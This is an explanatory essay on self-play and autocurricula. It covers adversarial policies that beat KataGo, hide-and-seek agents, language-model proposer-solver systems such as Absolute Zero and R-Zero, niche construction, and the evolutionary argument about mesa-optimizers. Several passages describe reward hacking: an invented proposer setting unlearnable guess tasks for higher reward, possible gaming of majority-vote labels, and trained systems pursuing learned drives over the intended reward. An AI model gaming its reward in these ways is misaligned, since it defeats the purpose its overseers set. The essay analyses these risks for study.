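The agents earned their reward against opponents that trained alongside them, so their behaviour might fail against other opponents. This happened to KataGo, a Go program that learned mainly by self-play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat it. These adversaries didn't play Go well, but they won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by tricking it into serious blunders. Human experts could learn to do the same.

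In the main attack, the adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones and then captures it. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. For one of them, KataGo's developer had already started a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. This version never lost to the original adversary. But after more training against it, using 8 per cent as much computation as the defence, the adversary won up to 92 per cent of games with a slight variant of its old strategy. Another adversary won 91 per cent of games with a completely different strategy, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.

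For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues set up an arms race much like an autocurriculum. In each of nine rounds, KataGo trained until it could beat the latest adversary, and then the adversary trained to beat KataGo again. With a modest amount of search, each new KataGo could typically beat all the earlier adversaries, which was real progress by the earlier test of playing agents against past opponents. But a new adversary that had taken no part in these rounds still won 81 per cent of its games against the final version. It needed less than 5 per cent of the computing and used yet another kind of ring.

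The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a different one, and ring attacks beat that network too. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that self-play causes the weakness. A program that meets only opponents with its own strengths and ways of judging a position may never have to correct a mistake they share. They ruled out the network type as the explanation but didn't test self-play directly.

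A Go program that loses a ring of stones may still be trying to win but misjudge the position, which would be a failure of ability and not of goals. The Go results are therefore weak evidence about goals, but they show that a long record of success against co-trained opponents can hide large weaknesses. Baker and colleagues don't report games against seekers trained specifically to beat a fixed team of hiders. The final defence, with every loose object locked, might be strong against any seeker, or only against seekers that learned from the same games.

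### Does reward become an aim?

Much of the theoretical argument about what trained agents aim for concerns AI systems far more capable than the hide-and-seek agents, but it applies to the same kind of training. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that algorithms such as PPO strengthen whatever computations led to reward, but that this does not by itself make the agent care about reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimizer only if it reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting the reward.

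Turner describes an AI that learns to throw away rubbish because a person presses a button to reward it. Each press strengthens the computations active at the time, such as those for recognising rubbish and picking it up. The AI may later discover what the button does and still have no motive to press it, because thinking about the button never led to reward.

Turner argues that selecting agents for high reward need not produce agents that want reward, because training selects just as strongly for seeking anything that always accompanies it. Suppose an agent earns reward only by reaching a certain object, and that object is the only red thing around. Training then selects equally for seeking reward, seeking the object and seeking red things. In hide-and-seek, a hider might likewise come to seek concealment or closed shelters.

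*When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that another writer, gwern, disagrees and considers reward the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Turner accepts that the algorithm may matter. Some methods are proven to find the best policy for a reward, but the proofs assume conditions that complex environments don't meet, such as trying every option often enough.

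The case for reward-seeking rests largely on simplicity. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, treats reward-seeking as a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that avoids unnecessary reasoning about means and ends. The report also describes two other kinds of motivation that would lead to behaviour about as successful in training as reward-seeking and similar aims would. An AI might pursue some further end that success in training helps it reach, or it might have a collection of narrower motives that together produce high reward.

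This argument is partly convincing in an autocurriculum. Training reinforces an aim at every stage if the aim stays useful against every opponent, whereas a habit may stop earning reward as soon as the opponents change. But an aim helps only if the agent can work out how to achieve it. The hiders took about 10 million games to learn to lock ramps away after seekers had started using them. An agent that understood ramps and was trying to stay hidden should have needed far fewer. The delay suggests that the hiders weren't choosing their actions by working out how to achieve an aim, although they may have had the aim and not understood ramps well enough to act on it.

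The least plausible explanation of the hiders' behavior is that they seek the reward itself. They don't receive the reward as an input, and they can affect it only by changing who sees whom or by leaving the arena. They may be trying to keep their team hidden, but that goal isn't obviously simpler than a set of habits. To pursue it fully, a hider would have to track whether seekers outside its view could see each of its teammates, while a rule for closing gaps can use just the objects in front of it.

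Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a motivation. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* treats a motivation as a way of predicting what an AI does, and Redwood Research stresses that this doesn't imply a matching mechanism inside the system. By that standard, hiders seek concealment if assuming that they do predicts their behaviour better than rival assumptions. The question still matters in practice. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the same behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes later, depending on what motivated it.

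### A test with transparent boxes

To tell these accounts apart, researchers would need a game in which a closed shelter doesn't hide anyone. They could take trained hiders, stop their learning, and make some of the boxes transparent, so that those boxes block a seeker's movement but not its view. They would also place an opaque wall within easy reach. The hiders could notice the difference because they would see the seekers through the boxes.

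A useful second test would be to remove a box from a finished fort in the middle of an ordinary game. This would help distinguish hiders that have learned the goal of a closed shelter from hiders that have learned only a routine for building one.

| What explains the hiders' behaviour | Transparent boxes near an opaque wall | A box removed from an ordinary fort |
|---|---|---|
| Habits tied to objects and the time left | Build the usual fort and stay in it | Mostly stay where they are |
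| Seeking a closed shelter | Build the usual fort and stay in it | Close the gap |
| Seeking concealment | Go behind the opaque wall | Close the gap or move out of view |

If a hider left its transparent fort when seekers approached, it might only be repeating the first habit it learned, which was to run from a seeker in view. Its choices during the preparation phase, while the seekers can't move, would be more informative. A hider that picked opaque boxes over transparent ones then would be preparing to hide rather than fleeing.

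If the hiders stayed in the transparent fort, they might not have understood that seekers could see through it. To apply Shah and colleagues' condition about ability, researchers could briefly train a copy of the hiders on transparent boxes. If the copy quickly learned to use the wall, the original hiders had the necessary ability and had been using it for something other than concealment.

Even a clear result would show only what the hiders seek, not what their network represents. Researchers can inspect a very small policy directly. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes an agent whose policy is a decision tree, a set of simple yes-or-no conditions that a person can read. The agent trained in a gridworld where the goal was always in the top right corner. The tree was good enough for that layout, but a reader could see that it contained no general rule for reaching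 the goal.

The hide-and-seek network has no such readable rules, but the method from the counting task could still give a partial answer. Researchers could freeze the policy and train a classifier to tell from its memory whether any seeker can currently see a hider. If the classifier succeeded, the information would be in the memory, but the policy might not use it. To test that, researchers would have to alter that part of the memory and check whether the hider behaved as if a seeker had seen it.

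Baker and colleagues don't report a test with transparent boxes or anything equivalent. The CoinRun experiments come closest, but they involve one agent in a different game. OpenAI published the code for building its environments, so making the transparent boxes should be easier than getting the trained hiders that the test also needs.

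## Language-model agents that set tasks for each other

In hide-and-seek, the agents changed each other's task while the simulation kept score by a fixed rule. Researchers now apply the idea to language models by having one copy of a model play against another or write problems for another to solve. Some of these systems still use a fixed program to keep score, while others use the models' own answers to determine what counts as correct.

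### Hide-and-seek with written notes

*AgentGarten* (October 2026), by researchers at MirroS and three Chinese universities, returns to hide-and-seek with one hider and one seeker. Both agents run on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model whose training ended before the first game. The hider prepares the arena alone, and then the seeker takes its turn. The agents get no coordinates and see only first-person video frames, which a neural network produces from the shapes in the scene. They act by writing short Python programs that move them or handle objects.

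Each role in these games has a playbook, a collection of short notes with one lesson per file, which changes while the model's parameters stay fixed. Both playbooks started empty. After every round of five games, each role reviewed its programs and the images it had seen, looked for failures, and added notes for the next round's agents to read. A new note for the hider can change the seeker's task and vice versa, so the set-up could in principle produce an autocurriculum made of text. Contact between agents isn't enough to produce an autocurriculum. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 on agents that shared messages during an evaluation, but they were not adapting to each other in training.

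By round 4, after at most 20 games, hiders were blocking an entrance with a movable panel. By round 10, after at most 50 games, a seeker had carried a ramp to an inner wall and climbed over. In one game the seeker's first leap fell short, so it moved the ramp closer and tried again. Blocking the entrance and using the ramp match the second and third of OpenAI's six stages. *AgentGarten* reports neither locked ramps nor box surfing.

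The abstract contrasts four rounds of learning with the "millions" that conventional reinforcement learning needed, and calls this a substantial gain in efficiency. The main text correctly says that the figures are not a direct ratio of sample efficiency. OpenAI's networks started from random parameters and had to learn to move before they could learn to build, while Astra had already learned from a vast amount of human writing, and the count of rounds excludes that training. One Python program can also carry out a long series of movements that OpenAI's agents had to choose step by step. The new agents had a harder job in one respect, because they had to work from images, while OpenAI's agents received the positions of visible objects directly.

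The two studies also date their milestones differently. OpenAI's stages began when a behaviour became common, whereas *AgentGarten* dates a stage by the behaviour's appearance in a recorded run of a few dozen games. In OpenAI's 2019 study, some seeker must have got over a wall by accident long before the behaviour became common.

Astra may have already known these strategies. OpenAI published its shelters and ramps in 2019, and newspapers and technology sites covered them at length, so a model trained on web text was very probably trained on descriptions of them. *AgentGarten* acknowledges that its agents have general knowledge of objects, tools and geometry, and describes their main difficulty as turning this knowledge into movement. It doesn't test whether they knew these particular strategies. One test would be to ask the model before the first game which strategies it expects. A better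 test would be to change the physics so that the published strategies fail and a different one works.

The hide-and-seek results include no scoring rule or win rates, so it is unclear whether the seekers' ramps made the hiders lose more often, or whether the hiders ever responded. They also include no comparison with agents that played as many games without notes. For four other worlds, the paper gives a score for every round, but each score comes from a single game. An agent driving a wheel loader in a quarry scored 30, 0, 30 and 90.9 out of 100, and luck may have had a large effect on both the 0 and the 90.9. On this evidence, a pretrained agent can learn to carry out the famous strategies within a few dozen games, but it is unclear whether competition made it think of them.

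### Games with a fixed winner

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) did change the model's parameters, training language models on noughts and crosses, Kuhn Poker (a very small poker game), and a simple negotiation game. As in hide-and-seek, one network plays both sides, and its instructions specify which side it is on. At each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. When the game ends, a program gives the winner +1 and the loser −1, or both 0 for a draw. The rewards always cancel, so two copies of the model can't both gain by cooperating, and neither can change what counts as a win.

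Training makes the text that the winner wrote more probable and the text that the loser wrote less so. Some sides have a built-in advantage, however, such as the first move in noughts and crosses. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average of the results for each side of each game and subtract it from the reward:

advantage = result − average result for that side of that game

Suppose the player who moves first averages +0.3 and the second averages −0.3. A draw then counts as −0.3 for the first and +0.3 for the second, and a win counts as +0.7 for the first and +1.3 for the second.

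Without this correction, the models' written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until a whole turn might be just the answer "bet". Their average on general reasoning tests fell from 44 to 40 per cent. Liu and colleagues wanted better reasoning but rewarded only winning, so the reward gave the models no separate incentive to keep reasoning once training became unstable. They attribute the collapse to noisy updates, so it doesn't show that the models had found a better way to win.

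Liu and colleagues also compared self-play with training against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The model that trained against Gemini won none of its games at step 16 and 62.5 per cent at step 384. The self-play model won between 50.9 and 52.3 per cent of its games against a copy of itself from 16 steps earlier. The researchers interpreted the rising win rate as exploitation of a static opponent and the steady one as a sign that self-play keeps the games challenging.

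The win rates alone don't support this reading, for the same reason that the reward curve in hide-and-seek was a poor guide to progress. If each version really beat its predecessor 52 per cent of the time, and the games had no cycles, the advantage would compound over 24 intervals, and the last version would beat the first in about 87 per cent of games. If the extra two points are noise, there may have been no progress. The reasoning tests are better evidence. On those tests, models trained against fixed opponents soon levelled off and gained less than the self-play model.

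The gains on these tests were large for some models. Self-play raised the average score of Qwen3-4B-Base, a 4-billion-parameter model with only its initial training, from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent on eight tests. Training it to imitate 25,000 games by a stronger model raised the average to only 39.7. But some of the improvement may not be specific to self-play. Before self-play, the base model won 17.5 per cent of its games of noughts and crosses against a stronger Gemini model, while a player that moved at random won 24.5 per cent. The base model was probably losing through garbled or illegal moves, which almost any training would reduce. An instruction-tuned model, which had learned to follow requests but had no self-play, averaged 57.6 per cent over six games, close to the self-play model's 59.5. Two models that already had further training before self-play gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points on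 the reasoning tests.

### Tasks checked by running code

In *SPIRAL*, an opponent can put a player in a difficult position but can't invent a new game. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes the tasks itself. A single network alternates between two roles, a proposer that sets programming problems and a solver that answers them.

Each problem consists of a program, an input and an output. In the two simpler kinds of problem, the proposer writes the program and the input, and Python runs them to get the output. The solver must work out either the output from the program and input, or an input that would make the program produce the output. In the third kind, the proposer takes an existing program and adds several inputs and a short description. The solver sees half of the resulting input-output pairs and must write a program that also works on the other half.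 A task is accepted only if its program runs in Python without errors, avoids certain risky packages, and gives the same output twice.

The solver earns 1 for an answer that Python confirms. The proposer's reward depends on the solver's success rate s over several attempts at the task:

proposer's reward = 1 − s, or 0 if s is 0 or 1

The reward is zero at s = 0 to stop the proposer from setting impossible tasks, and at s = 1 to stop it from setting trivial ones. The rule gives the highest reward to the hardest task that the solver gets right at least once, although Zhao and colleagues say that it rewards moderate difficulty the most. With eight attempts, a task that the solver gets right four times earns 0.5, and one that it gets right only once earns 0.875.

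Lucky guesses count as successes too, and this can separate the proposer's reward from its purpose. Imagine a program that scrambles its input through hundreds of steps, far too many for the solver to follow, and ends with one of four numbers. The solver can only guess, and is right a quarter of the time. Over eight attempts, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − ¼) − (¾)⁸ ≈ 0.65

where the second term allows for the occasions when all eight guesses fail and the proposer gets nothing. A task that the solver can reason through half of the time would earn about 0.50. So the proposer would do better with a task that teaches the solver nothing. The scrambling program is an invented case and shows what the formula permits, not what the proposer did.

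The solver has less opportunity for this. Python computes the correct output before the solver sees the problem, so an error is marked wrong even if the model makes it every time. However, Python doesn't check the reasoning. A version of the system built on Llama 3.1 occasionally wrote chains of thought that Zhao and colleagues found worrying, and they call for more work on safety in this kind of training.

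The only task supplied at the start was a program that returns its input unchanged. A 7-billion-parameter coding model then improved from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent on mathematics, although it had trained only on programs. Its combined average of 50.4 was 1.8 points above that of the best earlier model in the comparison, which had used 57,000 curated examples. "Zero data" refers only to this last phase of training, and what the model already knew seems to matter a great deal. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a 3-billion-parameter coding model, 10.2 for the 7-billion one and 13.2 for a 14-billion one.

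### Answers graded by majority vote

Python can't check most questions that people would like a language model to answer. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025) used no outside checker in *R-Zero*. They made two copies of a base model, a Challenger that writes mathematics questions and a Solver that answers them. The Solver attempts each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label, the answer that counts as correct.

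The Challenger trains first. If a share p of the Solver's ten answers matches the label, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|

minus a penalty if the question resembles others in the same batch. A five-to-five split earns the full 1, seven matching answers earn 0.6, and unanimity earns nothing. The Challenger then stays fixed and writes 8,000 questions, of which the system keeps those with three to seven matching answers. Finally the Solver trains on these questions, earning 1 whenever it gives the label and 0 otherwise. After that, the next round begins.

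Suppose the correct answer to a question is 15. Five of the Solver's attempts give 12, four give 15 and one gives 9. The most common answer, 12, becomes the label, and the Challenger earns the highest possible reward. In the next phase the Solver earns 1 for answering 12 and 0 for answering 15, so training makes the correct answer less likely. This couldn't happen in hide-and-seek, because a visible hider counted as seen whatever the agents believed. In *R-Zero*, the reward formula stays the same, but the answers that earn the reward depend on the Solver and change as it learns.

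Huang and colleagues measured how often the labels were right. In one analysis, they took 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and treated the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o as correct. In another, they used Google's Gemini. The scores below are averages on standard mathematics tests, on which the base model averaged about 42.6.

| Round | Correct labels, judged by GPT-4o | Correct labels, judged by Gemini | Solver's mathematics score |
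|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79% | 71.0% | 48.1 |
| 2 | 69% | 56.2% | 48.4 |
| 3 | 63% | 48.8% | 49.1 |
| 4 | not given | 42.2% | 46.5 |

Both judges found a steep fall, but their figures differ by up to 14 points, so neither column is exact. The judges are also language models and may make more mistakes as the questions get harder, in which case some of the apparent fall comes from their errors rather than the Solver's.

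The questions seem to have become harder. The Solver from the first round got 59 per cent of that round's questions right and 47 per cent of the third round's. The difficulty didn't rise steadily, though, because the original base model did slightly better on the second round's questions than on the first's.

The fall in accuracy has two possible explanations. The Challenger may have written sound questions that were too hard for the Solver, so the Solver's majority answer was wrong more often. Or it may have drifted towards vague or faulty questions, which earn the same reward because they also divide the Solver's answers. Only the second would be specification gaming. Dharna and colleagues mention that language models can manipulate labelling systems to raise their apparent performance, so gaming isn't far-fetched here, but the accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right. Mathematicians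 could find out by reading a sample of questions from each round and marking those that have no definite answer.

Surprisingly, the Solver's mathematics kept improving until the third round, when about half of its labels were wrong by Gemini's count. One reason may be that the training brings out abilities the model already had. Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models with random rewards, and Liu and colleagues note that such rewards can strengthen useful habits of a base model. A better test score is therefore weak evidence that the Solver learned mathematics from the labels.

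Only part of the improvement comes from a Challenger that adapts. In a control experiment, the Solver trained on questions from an untrained Challenger. This control accounts for 2.4 of the 7.4 points gained on the mathematics tests with the 4-billion-parameter model, and 3.5 of the 5.1 points gained with the 8-billion-parameter model. The remaining gain, about two thirds of the total in the smaller model and one third in the larger, came from changing the questions in response to the Solver, which is the part that resembles an autocurriculum.

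### Why the scores collapsed

Huang and colleagues found that the Solver's performance fell after enough rounds at every model size they tested. They doubt that worsening labels were the main cause. A model with 0.6 billion parameters began to decline after the first round, when 70.6 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion-parameter model was still improving when 48.8 per cent of its labels were right. The researchers suggest that the decline may instead come from training a model on its own output, which could make it lose variety or amplify its biases.

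The comparison rules out a single level of accuracy below which every model collapses. It is weaker evidence that bad labels are not the cause, because a small model might tolerate fewer of them. A cleaner test would keep the same Challenger and give the Solver correct answers. If the scores still collapsed, bad labels would not be the cause.

Sharing one network between the two roles made the results worse. The mathematics score peaked in the first round, rather than the third as it did with separate networks, and by the third round only 32.6 per cent of the labels were right. Huang and colleagues suspect that a model which sets and answers its own questions becomes overconfident. Hide-and-seek, *SPIRAL* and *Absolute Zero* all share a network between roles without this trouble, possibly because they use an outside scorer, so a blind spot shared by the roles doesn't affect the scoring.

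An outside scorer doesn't guarantee better results, however. When Huang and colleagues ran *Absolute Zero* on the same base models, *R-Zero* had the higher mathematics average in all four cases, by 1.0 to 3.5 points. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scoring method, because *R-Zero* was trained on mathematics and *Absolute Zero* on programming. Results on tests of general reasoning were mixed.

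### Attempts to anchor the score

Several later systems keep the loop between proposer and solver but tie part of it to something the models can't change. The method in *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) shows the Challenger a few human-written examples, then selects questions of middling difficulty from both the Challenger's output and a human collection. This should make the Challenger less likely to drift into nonsense, though the human examples don't correct wrong answers to new questions.

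*Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) concentrates on the answers. It cites *R-Zero*'s fall from 79 to 63 per cent and a fall from 72 to 61 per cent over three rounds in VisPlay, a similar system for questions about images. In the new method, a model turns an image into a structured description, and a program computes questions and answers from it. A visual checker tests each claim in the description separately. If the model gets a mug's colour wrong and puts it on the wrong side of a book, six of the description's eight claims might pass. The system trains the model on the descriptions it keeps. The method doesn't use a vote, but the program's answers depend on the description being correct, so if the checker wrongly accepts that the mug is blue, the label will still be wrong.

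In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the quality of the model's self-made labels improved over three rounds, even as it moved on to harder questions. The questions came from an existing pool, so no Challenger was rewarded for writing questions that made the Solver's answers disagree. This suggests that the Challenger's reward was a cause of the decline in label quality in *R-Zero*, although the newer method also uses some labelled data, which could have helped as much as the absence of that reward.

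A collapse does not always occur by the fourth round. *MM-Zero* (2026) reports a model for images and text whose score rose from 50.7 to 54.1 per cent after three rounds without outside data, and to 56.6 after five. *J-Zero* (2026) adds a judge to the self-evolving loop of challenger and solver. Such a judge might catch errors that a majority vote misses, but if it learns from the same material as the solver, the two could end up making the same mistakes.

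## Lasting constructions and the comparison with evolution

The simulation clears away every fort when a game of hide-and-seek ends, but a beaver's dam can outlast the beavers that built it. Beaver families often maintain a dam for decades, so later generations grow up beside a lake their ancestors made. The lake affects which of them survive and breed, partly through traits that have little to do with building, such as social behaviour and vulnerability to disease.

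The biologist John Odling-Smee introduced the term niche construction for such activity in 1988. It covers any change organisms make to their surroundings that alters the selection acting on them or on others. He called the lasting changes ecological inheritance, because descendants receive the altered surroundings along with their genes.

In *An introduction to niche construction theory*, Laland, Matthews and Feldman (2016) give two conditions for niche construction. An organism must significantly modify its environment, and the modification must affect selection on that organism or another, though it doesn't have to last. If a population then evolves in response, they call this evolution by niche construction.

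Hide-and-seek meets these conditions if training is treated as the counterpart of selection. Hiders build forts from boxes, which changes the seeker behaviour that earns reward, and the seekers learn to use ramps. But the game lacks ecological inheritance, because every new game starts with loose boxes. Forts are like the webs of spiders whose young have to spin their own. The hiders' constructions therefore can't accumulate into something that no single game could produce.

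### Milk and the genes for digesting it

Human babies can digest lactose, the sugar in milk, but only some adults can. Adults who can are common mainly in populations with a history of dairy farming. Biologists long favoured the explanation that the genetic variants for adult digestion spread first and made dairying possible.

The evidence now suggests instead that dairying came before the variant became common. *The Origins of Lactase Persistence in Europe* (Itan, Powell and colleagues, 2009) cites ancient DNA work which found that the main European variant was very rare or absent among early farmers in central Europe. *Evolution of Lactase Persistence* adds that people in Britain consumed milk products before the variant probably emerged there. People in Turkey were also already consuming milk, in populations where the ability to digest lactose as adults is still uncommon. Dairying therefore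 made the variant useful without guaranteeing that it would spread.

An invented example shows why the herds had to last. Suppose one person in a thousand carries the variant, and carriers leave 3 per cent more descendants per generation than non-carriers as long as there is milk to drink. In a simple model where each person has only one copy of each gene, the ratio of carriers to non-carriers grows by 3 per cent each generation. Carriers then become half the population after about 234 generations, or nearly 6,000 years. If people give up dairying after 100 generations, the advantage disappears while carriers are still under 2 per cent of the population.

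Biologists disagree about how much the idea of niche construction adds to such an explanation. Odling-Smee, Laland and Feldman made the strongest claims for it in their 2003 book *Niche Construction*. In a review of the book, *Niche Markets*, Manning and Godfray (2004) quote them as saying that niche construction "requires a reformulation of evolutionary theory". Laland later debated the question with four sceptics in a paper they wrote together, *The Niche Construction Perspective* (Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues, 2014).

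The sceptics see nothing unusual in the case of milk. They argue that farming changed the environment and natural selection acted as it would have after a change in the climate. Laland replies that a climate doesn't respond to the organisms living in it, whereas farming depends on what people know and do, and can change along with their genes over many generations. Mathematical models of this feedback behave differently from models that treat each trait separately. The sceptics want a successful prediction that standard theory couldn't explain, and they don't think anyone can supply one.

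Both sides accept the same facts about milk, and the paper itself concludes that their accounts currently differ more in style of explanation than in findings or predictions. *A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* points out that organisms' effects on selection have been part of evolutionary theory since Darwin, and that predators and prey are a standard example. Either side's vocabulary can be used to compare evolution with trained agents.

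A more useful disagreement is about whether niche construction tends to help the builder. Laland thinks it does on average in the short term, because selection or learning would remove harmful ways of altering the environment, though the effects may build up and do harm later. The sceptics see no reason to expect benefit rather than harm, and give the example of parasites that kill their host sooner by competing for its resources.

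### Shelters that offspring inherit

*Evolution of Complex Niche-Constructing Behaviors and Ecological Inheritance of Adaptive Structures* (Chiba, Suzuki and Arita, 2020) describes a simulation in which prey place boxes and boards to keep a predator away. A small neural network controls each prey, and a genetic algorithm sets the network's parameters by copying, mixing and mutating those of successful parents. Each prey starts with a fitness of 10 and loses a point each time the predator catches it.

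Each offspring inherits the objects in one parent's field, except that every object has a probability W of vanishing. An object therefore lasts n generations with probability

(1 − W)ⁿ

With W at 0.1, about 35 per cent of objects remain after ten generations. Setting W to 1 would reset the environment completely, as in hide-and-seek.

In an earlier version, where creatures had to cross two valleys, they did worst at intermediate values of W, so more inheritance isn't always better. Structures that had helped the parents tended to become unhelpful when only part of them survived. In the version with shelters, the results also depended strongly on whether offspring inherited their parent's location along with its objects, presumably because a shelter is of little use to a creature born outside it. The predator follows a fixed program, so the simulation has lasting constructions but no arms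 race.

### Other agents' crafting tables

Agents can also benefit from each other's constructions within a game. *An Efficient Open World Environment for Multi-Agent Social Learning* (Ye, Tao and Jaques, 2025) describes four agents in a simplified world based on Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and making tools. Each agent earned +1 for each of 22 achievements, such as eating a cow or placing a furnace, and a little more for staying healthy. Some tools require a crafting table, which takes wood to make, and any agent can use any table.

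When agents used a table, it was their own less than 10 per cent of the time, compared with the 25 per cent expected if they had chosen at random among the four agents' tables. Ye and colleagues point out that an agent is rewarded only for the first table it places, so afterwards it does better to find an existing one.

Agents placed with others got about as many achievements as agents alone, but were more likely to reach difficult ones such as collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools, which is plausible, though they didn't test agents that couldn't use each other's tables. Watching others evidently didn't help. New agents averaged 14.4 achievements when they could see trained experts and 15.4 when the experts were invisible but still left tables the newcomers could use, a difference within the margin of error.

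Competition didn't help either, as agents rewarded for attacking each other kept further apart and achieved less. A game continues until every agent is dead, so a table can presumably outlast its builder. But the researchers describe nothing that carries over from one game to the next except the agents' training.

### Populations that grow with success

In *Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2018), the number of agents carries over from episode to episode. The name refers to Thomas Malthus, who argued in 1798 that higher incomes made populations grow. Each "species" is a single neural network that controls many individuals, spread over "islands", which are separate copies of a game. If a species does well on an island, more of its members go there in later episodes.

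Let μᵢ be the share of a species on island i, and φᵢ its average return there. The update changes the island's weight in proportion to

μᵢ(φᵢ − the species' average return over all islands)

and another term keeps some individuals on poor islands. The total number of individuals is fixed, so growth on one island means decline elsewhere. A policy that works well in a small group thereby attracts a crowd in which it may no longer work.

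The researchers tested this in a game about clams. A young clam can swim until it settles, then stays in place and collects food for the rest of the 250 steps. Rich patches of food lie more than ten steps from the start. Settling 12 steps later forfeits less than 5 per cent of the ordinary food supply, but each extra step of swimming lowers the return unless the clam reaches a patch. A lone learner therefore learns to settle immediately. In a crowd, clams whose shells touch get no food, so they learn to spread out, and some find the patches.

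Agents trained in crowds of changing size consistently swam to the patches, even when tested alone. Agents trained alone never learned to do so reliably, even with a reward for curiosity. Agents trained in a group fixed at 32 also found the patches, though apparently less consistently, and they eventually went back to settling immediately. Much of the benefit therefore came from training with others, and the changes in group size may have helped mainly by preventing forgetting.

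Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025), in *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, suggest letting a pool of artificial genes change as well. They reward each agent for its own payoff plus the payoffs of others, each weighted by the share of genes the agent has in common with them. Two agents that share three quarters of their genes should then help each other whenever the cost is less than three quarters of the benefit. Their agents followed this rule in simple games. The researchers expect an arms race in richer worlds with evolving populations, but this is still a hypothesis.

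### Cultural memory

In their paper on autocurricula, Leibo and colleagues doubt that competition alone produces lasting progress. Other animals also compete, yet they haven't accumulated inventions as humans have. The researchers think humans differ because their exceptionally long cultural memory keeps them from endlessly learning and unlearning the same things.

In one proposed loop, a growing population competes harder for resources, and someone finds a better way to get them. Others copy it, and the population grows further. A large population also protects knowledge, because a technique is less likely to be lost when one master craftsman dies. In another proposed loop, societies punish aggressive members and gradually become more tolerant. This helps people communicate, and better communication makes rules easier to enforce.

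This is a hypothesis about human history, and Leibo and colleagues list reproducing such loops in a simulation as an open question. The hide-and-seek network stores skills in its parameters, but new training can overwrite them. The written playbooks in *AgentGarten* are closer to culture, since a note stays available until someone changes it. Those experiments were too short to show whether notes let strategies accumulate.

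### The evolutionary argument about AI goals

Human history also provides the main example in an argument about what trained AI systems will aim for:

1. Natural selection favoured fitness, roughly an organism's success in passing on its genes. It gave humans drives such as hunger and sexual desire, not a desire for fitness itself.
2. Humans used their abilities to remake their surroundings.
3. In these new surroundings, following the drives no longer reliably increases fitness. With contraception, for example, people can satisfy sexual desire without having children.
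4. Training resembles natural selection in the relevant way, because it favours behaviour that scores well without specifying the goal behind it.
5. Therefore, a trained system that becomes able to remake its surroundings may follow its learned drives at the expense of the original reward.

Evan Hubinger and colleagues gave an influential version of this argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). They are concerned with what they call mesa-optimizers, which are trained systems that search for ways to achieve a goal of their own. They argue that plants just carry out routines that selection has favoured, but humans can plan. Planning lets humans do things that evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and also do badly by evolution's standard, as when people decide not to have children.

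Hubinger and colleagues also explain why selection might favour drives over a desire for fitness. An infant that cared only about fitness would have to work out how a stubbed toe affected its chances of leaving descendants, whereas one driven to avoid pain has an immediate reason to be more careful.

When humans change their surroundings, their drives can stop promoting fitness. Whether this happens, and for how long, depends on how fast the surroundings change compared with how fast selection can respond. Farmers added milk to their diet, and in some populations selection had thousands of years to adjust their genes to it. Modern contraception, by contrast, has existed for only a few generations. In five generations, the variant in the invented example above, with its 3 per cent advantage, would go from 1 in 1,000 people to about 1.16 in 1,000.

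Quintin Pope's main objection is to comparing selection to training. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), he argues against using human evolution to predict that an AI's abilities will suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour doesn't. Genes build a brain with a way of learning and a system of rewards, and a person then acquires values from experience. Pope therefore compares training a network to learning within a lifetime, and evolution to a researcher's choice of learning algorithm and reward.

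On this view, people today differ from their ancestors as two networks trained on different data would, because they learn in today's world from birth. They are not like a network trained in one environment and then moved to another, since none of them grew up in the prehistoric environment.

Pope also attributes the sudden growth of human abilities to culture, which let people pass on what they learned. For most of our history before that, nearly everything people learned was lost when they died. AI training already preserves what a network learns, so he sees no reason to expect a similar jump. Leibo and colleagues also give cultural memory a central role, although they are answering a different question.

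A defender of the argument can reply that genes do install some preferences directly, and that these can cause problems. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet food meant ripe fruit, and it persists now that sweet food includes fizzy drinks. Under Pope's comparison, the taste for sugar would be a badly chosen reward rather than a goal that training failed to instil. The distinction affects how to fix the problem, but in either case people's behaviour departs from what selection favoured.

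The defender can also argue for a weaker resemblance, that neither selection nor training can distinguish between two goals that produce the same behaviour. But the CoinRun experiments already support that point on their own. The human case illustrates a possibility but doesn't show how likely it is, because it is a single history and its learning process differs from AI training in many ways.

### Where hide-and-seek fits

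Hide-and-seek is relevant to the premise that agents remake their surroundings, since the hiders build shelters. After the seekers learned to use ramps, the hiders must have kept building shelters for a time even though these no longer protected them well. This looks like a small version of the gap between what humans are driven to do and what increases their reproductive fitness.

But training continued under the original scoring rule, so the hiders kept adapting, and about 10 million games later they had learned to lock the ramps. In this respect, the game is more like dairy farming, which was followed by genetic adaptation to drinking milk, than like contraception. The evolutionary argument is most worrying for a system that changes its surroundings after its training has stopped, or faster than training can correct it, and neither happened in OpenAI's experiment.

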